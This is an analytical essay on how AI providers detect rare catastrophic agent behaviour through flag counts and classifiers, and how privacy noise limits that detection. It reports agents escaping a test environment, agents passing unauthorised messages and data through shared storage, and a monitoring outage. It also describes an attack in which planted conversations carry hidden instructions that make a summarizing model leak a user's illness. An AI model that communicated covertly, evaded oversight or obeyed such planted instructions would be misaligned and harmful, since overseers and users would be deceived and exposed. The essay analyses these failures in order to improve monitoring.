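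Companies publish few figures from real traffic, and those figures cover false positives more often than recall. The latest of the four Anthropic classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. An earlier system had flagged 0.38%. Since some flags may be correct, 0.05% is an upper limit on the false-positive rate. In the running example, that rate would produce up to 5,000 false flags a month, 500 times as many as the hypothetical dedicated detector produces. But Anthropic built this classifier to block dangerous answers, and a provider that only wanted to count the worst cases could set a stricter threshold and accept lower recall.

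OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes test results for Safety Reasoner, an internal model that compares content with written policies. Its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 83% on one set of labeled examples and 81% on another. When it judged each text under several policies at once, it got every label right for 52% of the texts. The F1 scores do not apply to live traffic, because precision depends on how common harmful content is.

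Safety Reasoner is also too slow to run on every session, so smaller classifiers select which ones it reviews. If they forwarded 90% of harmful sessions and Safety Reasoner flagged 90% of those, the combined recall would be 81%.

Recall can be far lower when the detection system isn't designed around the failures that actually occur. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Reviewers read transcripts of test conversations and compared their findings with those of the automated checks. In one batch, the checks caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 55%. In another, they flagged none of 100 conversations, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

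The AI model that graded one set of 220 conversations noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. But the system recorded a failure only if the agent crashed, failed to respond or broke a fixed rule, so the failure count was zero. Most of the notes concerned mishandled order confirmations, which the model usually filed under "brand voice" because the grading form had no category for them. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot estimate the true failure rate from such a count, because the formula gives zero divided by zero when a check has no recall and no false positives.

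### A separate counter for the gravest category

Instead of looking for catastrophes in a total of 10,000 mixed flags, the provider could run a dedicated detector for the gravest category and publish its count separately. Companies already run such detectors. In 2025, Anthropic deployed a classifier for conversations about building nuclear weapons, which it had developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent that year with two levels of automated monitoring for biological threats on all of the agent's traffic.

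A separate counter helps a great deal. The hypothetical detector with one false positive per million sessions produces about 11 flags a month. If the provider sets the alarm at 18 flags, 12 extra catastrophes in a month would set it off about 80% of the time. The mixed total would need 280 extra catastrophes for the same chance of detection. Noticing a doubling of the catastrophe rate would take about seven years with the separate counter, instead of 6,400.

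The bigger gain is that a reviewer can read all 11 flagged sessions in a day, with a 90% chance of finding this month's hospital session regardless of the total. Someone who receives only the count cannot identify that session, because 11 flags is normal for a month with or without a catastrophe.

It is also hard to show that a detector has so few false positives. In Anthropic's tests, the nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of concerning prompts and flagged no benign ones. The tests used a little over 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic's overall accuracy figure of 96.2% implies that only about 80 were benign. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could still be almost 4% after no errors in 80 prompts. Demonstrating a rate of one in a million would take 3 million benign sessions without an error.

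The classifier produced false positives in deployment when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news. It flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless, but it had to read them to do so. The number of false positives can change over time even when it is small. If a news story doubled the hypothetical detector's false positives from 10 to 20, it would add about as many flags as 11 catastrophes would.

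Coverage also limits the count. Anthropic initially ran the nuclear classifier on only a percentage of Claude's traffic. If that share were 10%, the count would leave out at least 90% of events, however good the classifier was.

A separate counter covers only the category it was designed to detect. Neither a nuclear nor a biological detector would flag the deletion of a hospital's records. The provider could add more counters, but if it had 20 independent ones, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per month, at least one would go off by mistake in 64% of months. Preventing this would require higher thresholds, and more catastrophes would then have to occur to trigger an alarm.

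Some kinds of seriously harmful behavior also look much like everyday work. Kramár and colleagues found cyberattacks especially hard to detect because harmful requests closely resemble common requests from people defending their systems. The hospital session would look much like an administrator's routine cleanup.

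## What is lost when flags are added together

A small change in the total number of flags is hard to notice, but some dangerous changes don't change the total at all, or even lower it. In those cases, neither more traffic nor a better classifier helps. To set classifier errors aside, we will assume for now that every flag marks a real problem of some kind.

### Severity

Suppose 10 of this month's 10,000 flags mark grave problems, such as an agent breaking into an account, and 9,990 mark mild ones, such as an agent editing the wrong file. Next month 50 are grave and 9,950 are mild. Grave problems have become five times as common, but the anomaly rate is 0.1% in both months. Even if the mild flags had stayed at 9,990, the total would have risen by only 40, well below the detection limit of 250. A provider that counted grave flags separately would see 50 where it expected 10, which practically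 never happens by chance.

Publishing the average severity would do little to reveal a rise in grave flags. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges at OpenAI that look for misbehavior in real ChatGPT conversations and score each problem from 0 (none) to 7 (most severe). If mild flags scored 1 and grave ones 7, an increase from 10 to 50 grave flags among 10,000 would raise the average only from 1.006 to 1.03. A weighted total that counted each grave flag as 1,000 mild ones would roughly triple, from 19,990 to 59,950. But somebody has to choose the weight, and the total also depends on the judge. Sheahan found that more capable judges gave scores closer to those of human experts, so switching judges could change the total even if behavior stayed the same.

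The clearest real case comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that had produced the main model involved. Agents working on separate tasks had sometimes left each other messages in shared storage, although nobody had given them a tool for communicating. The overall rate of this unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat during the run, but the rate of its more significant forms, such as passing on data that the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted the two rates side by side and magnified the scale for the second, so the significant cases were probably a small part of the total.

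OpenAI obtained both rates by reviewing the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, after it already knew what to look for. Someone watching only the overall rate during training would have had no reason to investigate, and would have had to read the messages to separate the serious ones from the trivial ones. The evidence comes from one training run that OpenAI graded itself, so it doesn't show how often a problem worsens in deployment while the overall rate stays flat. OpenAI has since said that it will set thresholds based on severity for intervening in training runs.

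### A changing mix of traffic

The total can also fall while every kind of session gets worse. Suppose the provider's traffic consists of coding sessions, where agents can do more damage and draw more flags, and ordinary chat:

| | Share of sessions, before | Flags per 100,000, before | Share of sessions, after | Flags per 100,000, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 200 | 25% | 240 |
| Chat | 60% | 50 | 75% | 60 |
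| All sessions | 100% | 110 | 100% | 105 |

Flags have become 20% more common in both coding and chat, but the overall rate has dropped because chat now makes up more of the traffic. In 10 million sessions, the total falls from 11,000 flags to 10,500. This drop is nearly five standard deviations, so a statistical test would show a clear improvement. Ten times the traffic would make that wrong conclusion look even more certain.

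Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) notes that Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had mentioned similar effects about 50 years earlier. As *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains, the result involves no logical contradiction. An overall rate is an average weighted by the size of each group, and here the weights changed. The provider can correct for this by applying the new rates to the old mix:

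0.40 × 240 + 0.60 × 60 = 132 flags per 100,000

This is 20% above the old figure of 110, as it should be. The correction requires separate counts of flags and sessions for each kind of task.

Pooling can also hide a real change without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such harm, but when the researchers separated them by context, they found significantly worse performance in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

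### Denominators and time windows

A rate also depends on whether the provider counts users or messages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and in 0.01% of messages. For possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicide, they were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, though the message figure used a broader definition. By these estimates, emotional reliance was as common as suicidal intent among users but less common than suicidal thinking in messages.

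Different denominators can also give opposite trends. If a new agent takes on jobs four times as long, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and its flag rate per session doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, its flag rate per token halves. A hospital deciding whether to give the agent a job needs to know the risk per job. A researcher studying whether the model has become more likely to misbehave at each step would find the rate per token more useful.

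What counts as a session can also change. OpenAI trains its frontier models to divide work among a small number of subagents. Suppose a job that used to run as one session now runs as a main agent and four subagents, and the provider counts each as a session. If each job still produces one flag, the rate per session falls by 80% even though no job has become safer.

The time window matters most when problems come in bursts. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to one Claude model in its worst hour, on August 31, 2025. If traffic was even throughout August, the requests affected in that hour were about 0.02% of the month's total.

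In the running example, about 14 flags arrive in an average hour. To limit false alarms to 5% of months across all 720 hourly tests, the provider would set the hourly threshold at 31 flags. Suppose the misleading backup update described earlier leads to 24 catastrophes within one hour. With 90% recall, these add about 22 flags. The hourly test raises an alarm about 80% of the time, compared with about 8% for the monthly test.

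The monthly test is better at finding slow changes. If 250 extra flags arrive evenly over the month, each hour gets only about a third of a flag more than usual, and the hourly test will almost certainly miss the increase. A provider therefore needs both tests. It would also have to adjust the hourly threshold for the time of day, since traffic usually varies between day and night.

### Harm spread over several sessions

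When an attacker spreads harm over many ordinary-looking sessions, counting flags by account can reveal some of the pattern that a single total hides. Suppose the provider has 500,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and one account belongs to an attacker who uses all 20 for a single project. The attacker's sessions look slightly odd, so each has a 10% chance of being flagged, compared with 0.1% for everyone else's. On average, the attacker adds two flags to the month's 10,000, which nobody will notice. But if the provider counts flags by account, the attacker's account has a 61% chance of having two or more, while only about 94 other accounts will reach two by chance. Staff could check a list that short. A real list would be longer because some harmless users draw many flags, but making it requires only account identifiers, not the content of sessions.

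An attacker who uses a different account for each session would not appear on the list. To find such a pattern, the provider has to compare the sessions' contents. Anthropic's Clio does this by grouping conversations with similar meanings. Tamkin and colleagues found no single conversation in the spam network mentioned earlier that broke Anthropic's rules, but they could detect the network from a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. Tamkin and colleagues also report a group of conversations from accounts that all used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play.

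The connection can also be between one person's separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a user who hints at wanting to hurt someone in one conversation and makes a harmless-looking request in another. To address this, OpenAI has a model write a safety summary, a short factual note about the earlier conversation that ChatGPT uses later only if there is a serious safety concern. In tests spanning several conversations, OpenAI's updates improved the rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. The tests used deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often such connections occur in ordinary traffic.

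AI agents can create these connections without any user intending it. In the training run that OpenAI reviewed, an agent would save a note in shared storage as a reminder or to test a system. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and start using the storage to collaborate. A reviewer who saw only the first agent's session would see the note being saved but not the collaboration that followed.

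### What totals reveal that single sessions do not

Adding sessions together also has advantages. Suppose an update lowers the share of coding tasks an agent completes from 80% to 77%. Reading one failed task can't establish whether the update caused the failure, since one task in five failed before. But comparing 2,300 tasks from before the update with 2,300 from after has about an 80% chance of revealing the drop.

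Real regressions are often harder to find than this. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding tool worse. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It then introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Finally, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt code quality. The changes affected different traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

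Users' complaints showed that something was wrong, but Anthropic at first had trouble telling them apart from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. When it later removed instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed that the instruction about length caused a 3% drop. A separate count for sessions that had been idle for an hour might have led engineers to the bug sooner, but they would have needed a reason to single out those sessions.

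Counting problems by type can also show how a new model differs from the last one. Sheahan's AI judges grouped the problems they found in ChatGPT conversations and reproduced differences that OpenAI already knew about. For example, GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o, but more of its problems concerned tone. Some problems hardly mattered individually. In one conversation, the assistant ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to go on, and the user eventually told it to stop.

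A single session also can't show that a monitor has stopped working, because an unflagged session looks the same whether the classifier cleared it or never ran. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's monitoring stopped working from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. A setting that turned off blocking there also turned off the logging of flags. Roughly 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges on these platforms without the classifiers meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons.

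Anthropic later had one of its models scan the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197, or about 109 a month. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate security tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The scan used a different detector from the one that should have been running, so it gives only a rough idea of how many flags to expect. A separate monthly count for these platforms would have shown zero flags in about 12 million exchanges, month after month, which would have been a strong sign that the classifier was off. The company-wide total would not have shown a drop, because those flags had never been part of it. The separate count would also have had to be reported with the number of exchanges, since zero flags could mean that nobody was using the platforms.

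Totals also show slow drift well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began counting the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed goblins and gremlins in its metaphors asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A single goblin in an answer would not have suggested a change. Even the totals did not look alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

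Splitting the total by user group provided the first clue. Users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in their responses as in others. OpenAI then compared outputs from training and found that the reward for sounding nerdy favored answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit had also spread to responses without that personality.

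The total number of mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, but this was a change in the mix of traffic. Removing a setting that produces two-thirds of the mentions lowers the total even if the model keeps using the words everywhere else. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### Breaking the total down

A provider can recover some of the lost information by publishing several totals instead of one. Counts by severity would show the fivefold rise in grave flags, and counts by task would show the rises in coding and chat. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends something similar for measuring how well models reflect the views of different populations. A model can match a country's overall opinions while misrepresenting every group within it, because the errors cancel out, so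 the paper recommends reporting the score for the group with the worst result alongside the overall score. It also warns that good results for each age group and each gender don't guarantee good results for each combination of the two. Likewise, a provider's flag rates could look normal for coding and for hospitals but not for coding in hospitals.

Each split leaves fewer flags in each cell, however. Suppose the provider sorts its 10,000 flags by four grades of severity, 10 kinds of task and 25 industries. This gives 1,000 cells with an average of 10 flags each. If every cell had exactly that expected count, the detection limits would be:

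| What the provider tests | Expected flags | Threshold for an alarm | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly total | 10,000 | 10,165 | 250 extra flags (2.5%) |
| One cell, chosen in advance | 10 | 16 | 9 extra flags (90%) |
| All 1,000 cells, with a 5% chance of any false alarm | 10 | 25 | 19 extra flags (190%) |

The last row needs a higher threshold because testing all 1,000 cells at a threshold of 16 would produce about 49 false alarms a month. Even with the higher threshold, testing cells separately can detect a concentrated problem from 19 extra flags in one cell, while testing the total requires 250. The total is better for detecting a problem that affects everyone slightly, because 250 extra flags spread evenly would add only one flag for every four cells.

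*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests confidence intervals or shrinkage to stop people from reading too much into small cells. Shrinkage moves each cell's estimate toward the average, and moves it further when the cell has less data. Suppose the true rates of different cells usually vary by about 20%, and one cell has 25 flags in a month when the provider expected 10. A standard Bayesian calculation would put that cell's underlying rate at about 14 flags a month, attributing most of the excess to chance. This is sensible for ordinary variation between industries, but if the 25 flags come from a new and dangerous failure in one industry, shrinkage makes it look much milder than it is. A provider looking for catastrophes should therefore check the raw counts too.

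Splitting the counts into more categories doesn't always bring the provider closer to the right answer. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* shows that a comparison can reverse again each time another factor is added. In its medical example, the treatment with the better overall success rate had the worse rate among patients with large kidney stones, 69% against 73%. A provider therefore can't choose its categories from the counts alone. It has to know something about what makes a session dangerous, such as whether the agent had access to an administrator's password.

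The cells that matter most for catastrophes are also the smallest. If the provider normally sees no grave flags from agents doing backup work in hospitals, a single one is worth investigating immediately. That flag is also close to a case-level signal, because an outsider who knows which hospitals use the product might guess which hospital it came from. Privacy rules therefore often remove such small cells before release.

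## Noise and suppression added for privacy

Providers remove small counts from tables, or add random noise, so that published figures stay nearly the same whether or not a particular session is in the data. This protects a hospital's patients, for example, but it also hides a session in which an agent deleted their records.

Differential privacy states this aim as a mathematical guarantee. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A randomized method M for producing the published output is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

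Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The inequality must hold whichever of the two sets has the extra record. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on the data. One record can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, and by at most 2.72 at ε = 1.

The standard method for counts is the Laplace mechanism, in which the provider adds a random number x, positive or negative, with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). One extra session moves the true count by 1, which changes the density of any published value by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or 1.4 flags at ε = 1. If one record could change the count by as much as 20, the provider would need noise 20 times as large.

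The provider also has to choose the protected unit, which is what counts as one record. It could be a conversation, all of a user's conversations, or all of a customer's users. If each user has 20 sessions a month, protecting users at ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of 28 flags, compared with 1.4 for protecting single conversations. Protecting a hospital chain with 100,000 sessions would require far more, so a provider that protects customers has to cap how much each one can add to the total. All of the chain's sessions then count as one record, whether the agent deletes one database or fifty.

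### The limit on power

The definition covers every set of outputs, including the set of published figures that would set off an alarm. Let D be a month with no catastrophes and D′ the same month with one catastrophic session added. The probability of an alarm is the false-alarm probability for D and the power for D′, so the power is at most e^ε times the false-alarm probability. If k records differ, we can get from D to D′ by adding them one at a time, and each step multiplies the limit by e^ε. Therefore:

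power ≤ e^(kε) × false-alarm probability

Suppose the provider runs 20 counters and accepts a false-alarm probability of 0.001 a month for each, so about 2% of months have at least one false alarm. At ε = 1, one catastrophic session can raise a counter's chance of an alarm from 0.1% to at most 0.27%. Raising that chance to 80% requires e^k to be at least 800, where k is the number of catastrophic sessions, so k must be at least seven. This limit applies to every statistical test, because the inequality holds for any rule that turns the published figures into an alarm.

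The limit belongs to the theory of private hypothesis testing, which studies how much data a test needs when its result must not depend much on any one record. For a yes-or-no test, *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (Canonne, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) requires that one record change neither the probability of a yes nor the probability of a no by more than a factor of e^ε. The requirement on the probability of a no lowers the highest possible power with seven catastrophic sessions to 78%, so the true minimum for 80% power is eight sessions.

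The Laplace mechanism comes very close to these limits. On a counter that would read zero without the noise, an alarm threshold of 6.2 gives the required false-alarm probability of 0.001. The alarm then goes off 0.27% of the time after one catastrophe, 77% after seven, and 92% after eight.

Canonne and colleagues also work out, up to constant factors, how many records the best private test needs. When the outcome is common, privacy raises that number only slightly. Distinguishing a rate of 50.5% from 49.5% takes on the order of 10,000 records without privacy, and a guarantee of ε = 1 adds about 100. For an event that goes from never happening to happening in a share α of records, a test needs about 1/α records without privacy and about 1/(αε) with it. If α is one in 10 million and ε is 0.1, the test needs about 100 million sessions instead of about 10 million, or ten months of data instead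 of one.

By definition, differential privacy makes a single catastrophe as hard to detect as a single patient's conversation, because detecting either one from published figures is the same statistical problem. A test on those figures could detect a single catastrophe with 80% power and a 0.1% false alarm rate only if ε were at least 6.7. At that ε, one person's presence in the data could also make some outputs 800 times as likely.

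### Central and local noise

Whether the noise matters depends on how much the count would vary without it and on who adds it. In the central model, the provider collects accurate flags and adds noise once, to the total. In the local model, the user's device or the customer's server randomizes each report before sending it, so the provider never holds accurate data.

One local method is randomized response. At ε = 1, each session's software reports the true result, flagged or not flagged, with 73% probability and the opposite result otherwise. Of the provider's 10 million reports, about 2.7 million would be marked "flagged," nearly all of them incorrectly. The provider can correct for the known error rate, but the random errors would still give the estimated number of flags a standard deviation of about 3,000.

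| Count, with ε = 1 per session | Deviation from chance alone | Deviation of the privacy noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 mixed flags, central noise | 100 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 10,000 mixed flags, local noise | 100 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 11 flags from a dedicated detector, central noise | 3.3 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| A counter that normally reads zero, central noise | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Central noise raises the detection limit for the monthly total, about 250 flags, by a small fraction of one flag. Local noise raises the limit to about 7,500 flags, so flags would have to become 75% more common for the provider to notice.

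The last row matters most for catastrophes. Without noise, a single event stands out on a counter that normally reads zero. With central noise, a published 1 is almost no evidence that an event occurred. If the provider published 1,000 such counters, noise alone would push more than three of them above 5 each month, on average.

Local noise makes rare events almost impossible to detect. According to *Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Local Differential Privacy and Communication Constraints* (Pensia, Asadi and colleagues, 2023), when ε is at most 1, the number of reports needed to tell two rates apart grows with 1/(ε² × the difference squared). For a new event that occurs once in 10 million sessions, that is about 100 trillion sessions at ε = 1, or roughly 800,000 years of the provider's traffic. A larger ε reduces the number of reports needed, but by the paper's formula, local privacy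 would stop increasing that number only at an ε of around 16. One person's data could then change the probability of a report by a factor of nearly 9 million.

### Repeated releases

Each release about the same people weakens the privacy guarantee. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, Google, 2025) explains that two analyses of the same data, each with parameter ε, together give a guarantee of 2ε. A provider therefore has a privacy budget, the highest total ε it is willing to reach, and every figure it publishes uses part of that budget.

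If one session could affect all 20 of the provider's counters, a total budget of 1 would leave 0.05 for each. The noise on each counter would then have a standard deviation of 28 flags. Detecting a new kind of catastrophe that appears on only one counter would take more than 140 cases in a month, with the same false-alarm probability and 80% power.

Splitting a count uses no more of the privacy budget if each session falls into exactly one part. The provider could publish 720 hourly counts, each at ε = 1, for the same budget as one monthly count. The noise in the sum of those counts would have a standard deviation of 38 flags, still well below the standard deviation of 100 that arises by chance.

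This works only if the protected unit is a session. A user who comes back every month is in every monthly figure, so a year of releases at ε = 1 uses a privacy budget of 12 for that user. Because a monitor has to keep publishing for as long as the system is in use, a provider that protects users must either add more noise to each figure or accept a guarantee that weakens every month.

### Minimum sizes and private categories

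Many companies use a simpler rule and publish nothing about groups below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT published only results that covered at least 100 users. If one catastrophe happened each month, each involving a different user, a category for catastrophes would take more than eight years to reach 100 users. Even the 24 catastrophes that the misleading backup update described earlier caused within an hour would fall short of a minimum of 50.

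Differential privacy imposes its own minimum when the categories come from the data. Suppose the provider's software writes headings based on the sessions it reads, and only the hospital session would lead it to write "agent deletes patient records." Without that session, the probability of the heading appearing would be zero. Since e^ε times zero is zero, an ε-differentially private method could never publish the heading.

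Systems that discover categories therefore use a slightly weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. With δ at one in 100,000, the heading would have at most a one in 100,000 chance of appearing. The usual method counts the sessions that mention each keyword, adds noise to each count, and keeps only the keywords whose noisy count is above a threshold.

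*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this threshold. At ε = 1 and the same δ, the threshold is 11 sessions if each session contributes one keyword, and 55 if each can contribute five. This method almost certainly leaves out a heading for a kind of catastrophe that nobody has seen before, which is the kind that most needs one.

### How Clio and Urania work

Anthropic's Clio uses minimum sizes and instructions to language models, without formal noise. It processes conversations in four steps:

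1. A model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private information.
2. Software turns one attribute into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, again with instructions to leave out private details.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

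Clio requires each group to contain a minimum number of both conversations and accounts. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example. Another model then removes any group whose summary still contains private information, which Tamkin and colleagues define broadly enough to include anything that identifies a business with 15 employees. They decided against differential privacy because it is hard to apply to free text.

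In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio put 94% in the right high-level category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can describe common uses. But Clio would probably summarize the hospital session as a request to repair a backup job and group it with many similar, harmless requests. If the summary did mention the deletion, the session might end up in a group of its own, which Clio would drop.

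Google's Urania follows the same general plan but gives each step a formal privacy guarantee. It first groups conversations with a differentially private clustering method, which publishes noisy group centers. It then adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups below a threshold. It samples conversations from each remaining group, and a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the summary from the top keywords without seeing any conversation. The total ε is the sum of the values used in each step.

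Urania's privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, and Liu and colleagues leave protection for all of a user's conversations to future work. They tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured what share of the topics found by a version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Without privacy noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics. With a total ε of about 17, which they call very low privacy, it covered 72%. It covered 46% at about 14 and 8% at about 5, their strongest setting. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

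Even the strongest of these settings gives much weaker privacy than the ε = 1 used above. The first step down was the most informative, because the number of groups fell by only 11% while coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not identify which kinds from their evaluation.

When a language model compared summaries from Urania and the Clio-like system, it preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. Knop and Liu suggest that common keywords make summaries more concise and focused. But Urania's summaries can also lose details that a reader would need, such as a hospital reading an incident report. In one example from the original paper, a user asked whether the assistant speaks Russian. The Clio-like system put this under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered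 Applications and Open Source Technology."

Google has since used Urania on real traffic. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) sorted 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 into about 800 groups. They kept the total per-conversation ε for all their statistics to 0.04 or less and removed groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The results describe popular uses in detail, from restaurant menus to portraits in the style of Rembrandt.

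At ε = 0.04, if the false-alarm probability is 0.1%, one conversation can raise the probability of an alarm to at most 0.104%. Reaching 80% power would take about 180 catastrophic conversations. Tucker-Ray and colleagues were not looking for rare events, and they call their results directional rather than precise. They could not check the classifications by reading conversations or see whether a user came back with a related request.

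### Attempts to keep more detail

To make private summaries lose less information, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues replaced the private clustering with privately selected keywords in *CALLIOPE* (October 2026). A language model then proposes topics from those keywords. Under stricter privacy, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader, but they still make sense. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues found that this worked better than Urania at small values of ε. The method describes ordinary traffic better, but it suppresses rare keywords for the same mathematical reason.

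*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare categories directly. Its system discovers categories privately, then uses a model to generate others that may have fallen below the threshold. On one collection of real chats, it answered factual questions about the data correctly 12.7 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. The model could well generate "deletion of patient records" as a category, which would supply the missing heading, but the noise in its count would still hide a single case.

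*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a third system, DP-SPIN, which starts from a fixed list of concepts chosen without looking at the private data. Each record contributes a total weight of at most 1, split among a few concepts. DP-SPIN sums the weights for each concept, adds noise, and publishes only the concepts with the largest totals. A language model writes a report from these figures alone, and a separate program rejects any number, comparison or ranking that the figures don't support.

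DP-SPIN can also protect users. It adds up each user's weights and scales them down if the total exceeds a fixed limit, so one very active user cannot dominate the result. Because its list of concepts stays the same, an analyst can compare the same concept from month to month, which is difficult with Urania's changing groups. The fixed list is useful for tracking catastrophes, but selecting only the largest concepts could leave them out. A provider would have to publish the catastrophe counter every month whatever its size, and the limit on statistical power would still apply to it.

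### What heuristic protection leaks

Given these drawbacks, a provider might prefer Clio's informal safeguards, which keep more detail. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack on them. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that mention the same facts. These are likely to be grouped with the target's conversation, which brings the group to exactly 50. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions that lead the summarizing model to name the disease. Without the target's conversation, the group has only 49 and Clio drops it. The attacker can therefore use the minimum size, which was meant to protect users, to confirm that the published summary includes the target.

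Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 real chats and invented medical conversations as targets. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attack extracted the disease for 65% of targets and was almost never wrong. With Anthropic's Claude models, for which Clio's instructions were written, it named a disease for only 17% of targets but was right every time. In a related test, Clio's automated privacy check caught none of the 163 successful leaks and gave more than half of them its best privacy rating.

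The attack gets harder as the data grow. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 2% of targets on the Claude models. Clio's real runs can cover millions of conversations, so the risk to any one user is probably much smaller than the headline figure. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. In August 2026, it began a pilot in which outside researchers study Claude's usage data through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Outside auditors for the pilot could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider people outside Anthropic who plant conversations and then read the published summaries.

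They also tried the attack on Urania. At ε = 25, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models, because the noise put unrelated diseases into the summaries. At ε = 50, accuracy was between 58% and 100%. The formal guarantee at ε = 25 provides almost no protection, since e^25 is about 72 billion, but the noise still blocked many attacks that Clio's layers of instructions did not.

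This is a strong case for formal guarantees in anything outsiders will read, but a weaker one inside a company, where the provider controls who sees the output and can punish misuse.

### Exempting misuse from protection

One could reply that privacy protections were never meant to cover catastrophes. A person who uses an agent to break into a hospital's systems has a much weaker claim to privacy than the hospital's patients do. The provider could publish the exact number of confirmed cases of such misuse and add noise only to everything else.

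Some variants of differential privacy protect ordinary records but not anomalous ones, by requiring the inequality only when D and D′ differ in an ordinary record. The limit on power then doesn't apply to a catastrophic session, so a counter that normally reads zero can go to exactly 1.

Deciding which records lose protection is difficult. "Anomalous" often just means unusual, and a patient with a rare disease has done nothing wrong. Such people are also the easiest to identify, so they need the protection most. If a record counts as anomalous because few others resemble it, one person's data can also change whether another person is protected.

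Using a classifier to decide which sessions lose privacy protection would again produce false positives. The dedicated detector described earlier flags about 11 sessions a month, of which 10 are harmless, so removing protection from every flagged session would mostly expose innocent people. If the detector missed the hospital session, that session would stay hidden. Even a correct flag can expose people who meant no harm, such as the users in the hospital case and the patients whose data may be in the transcript.

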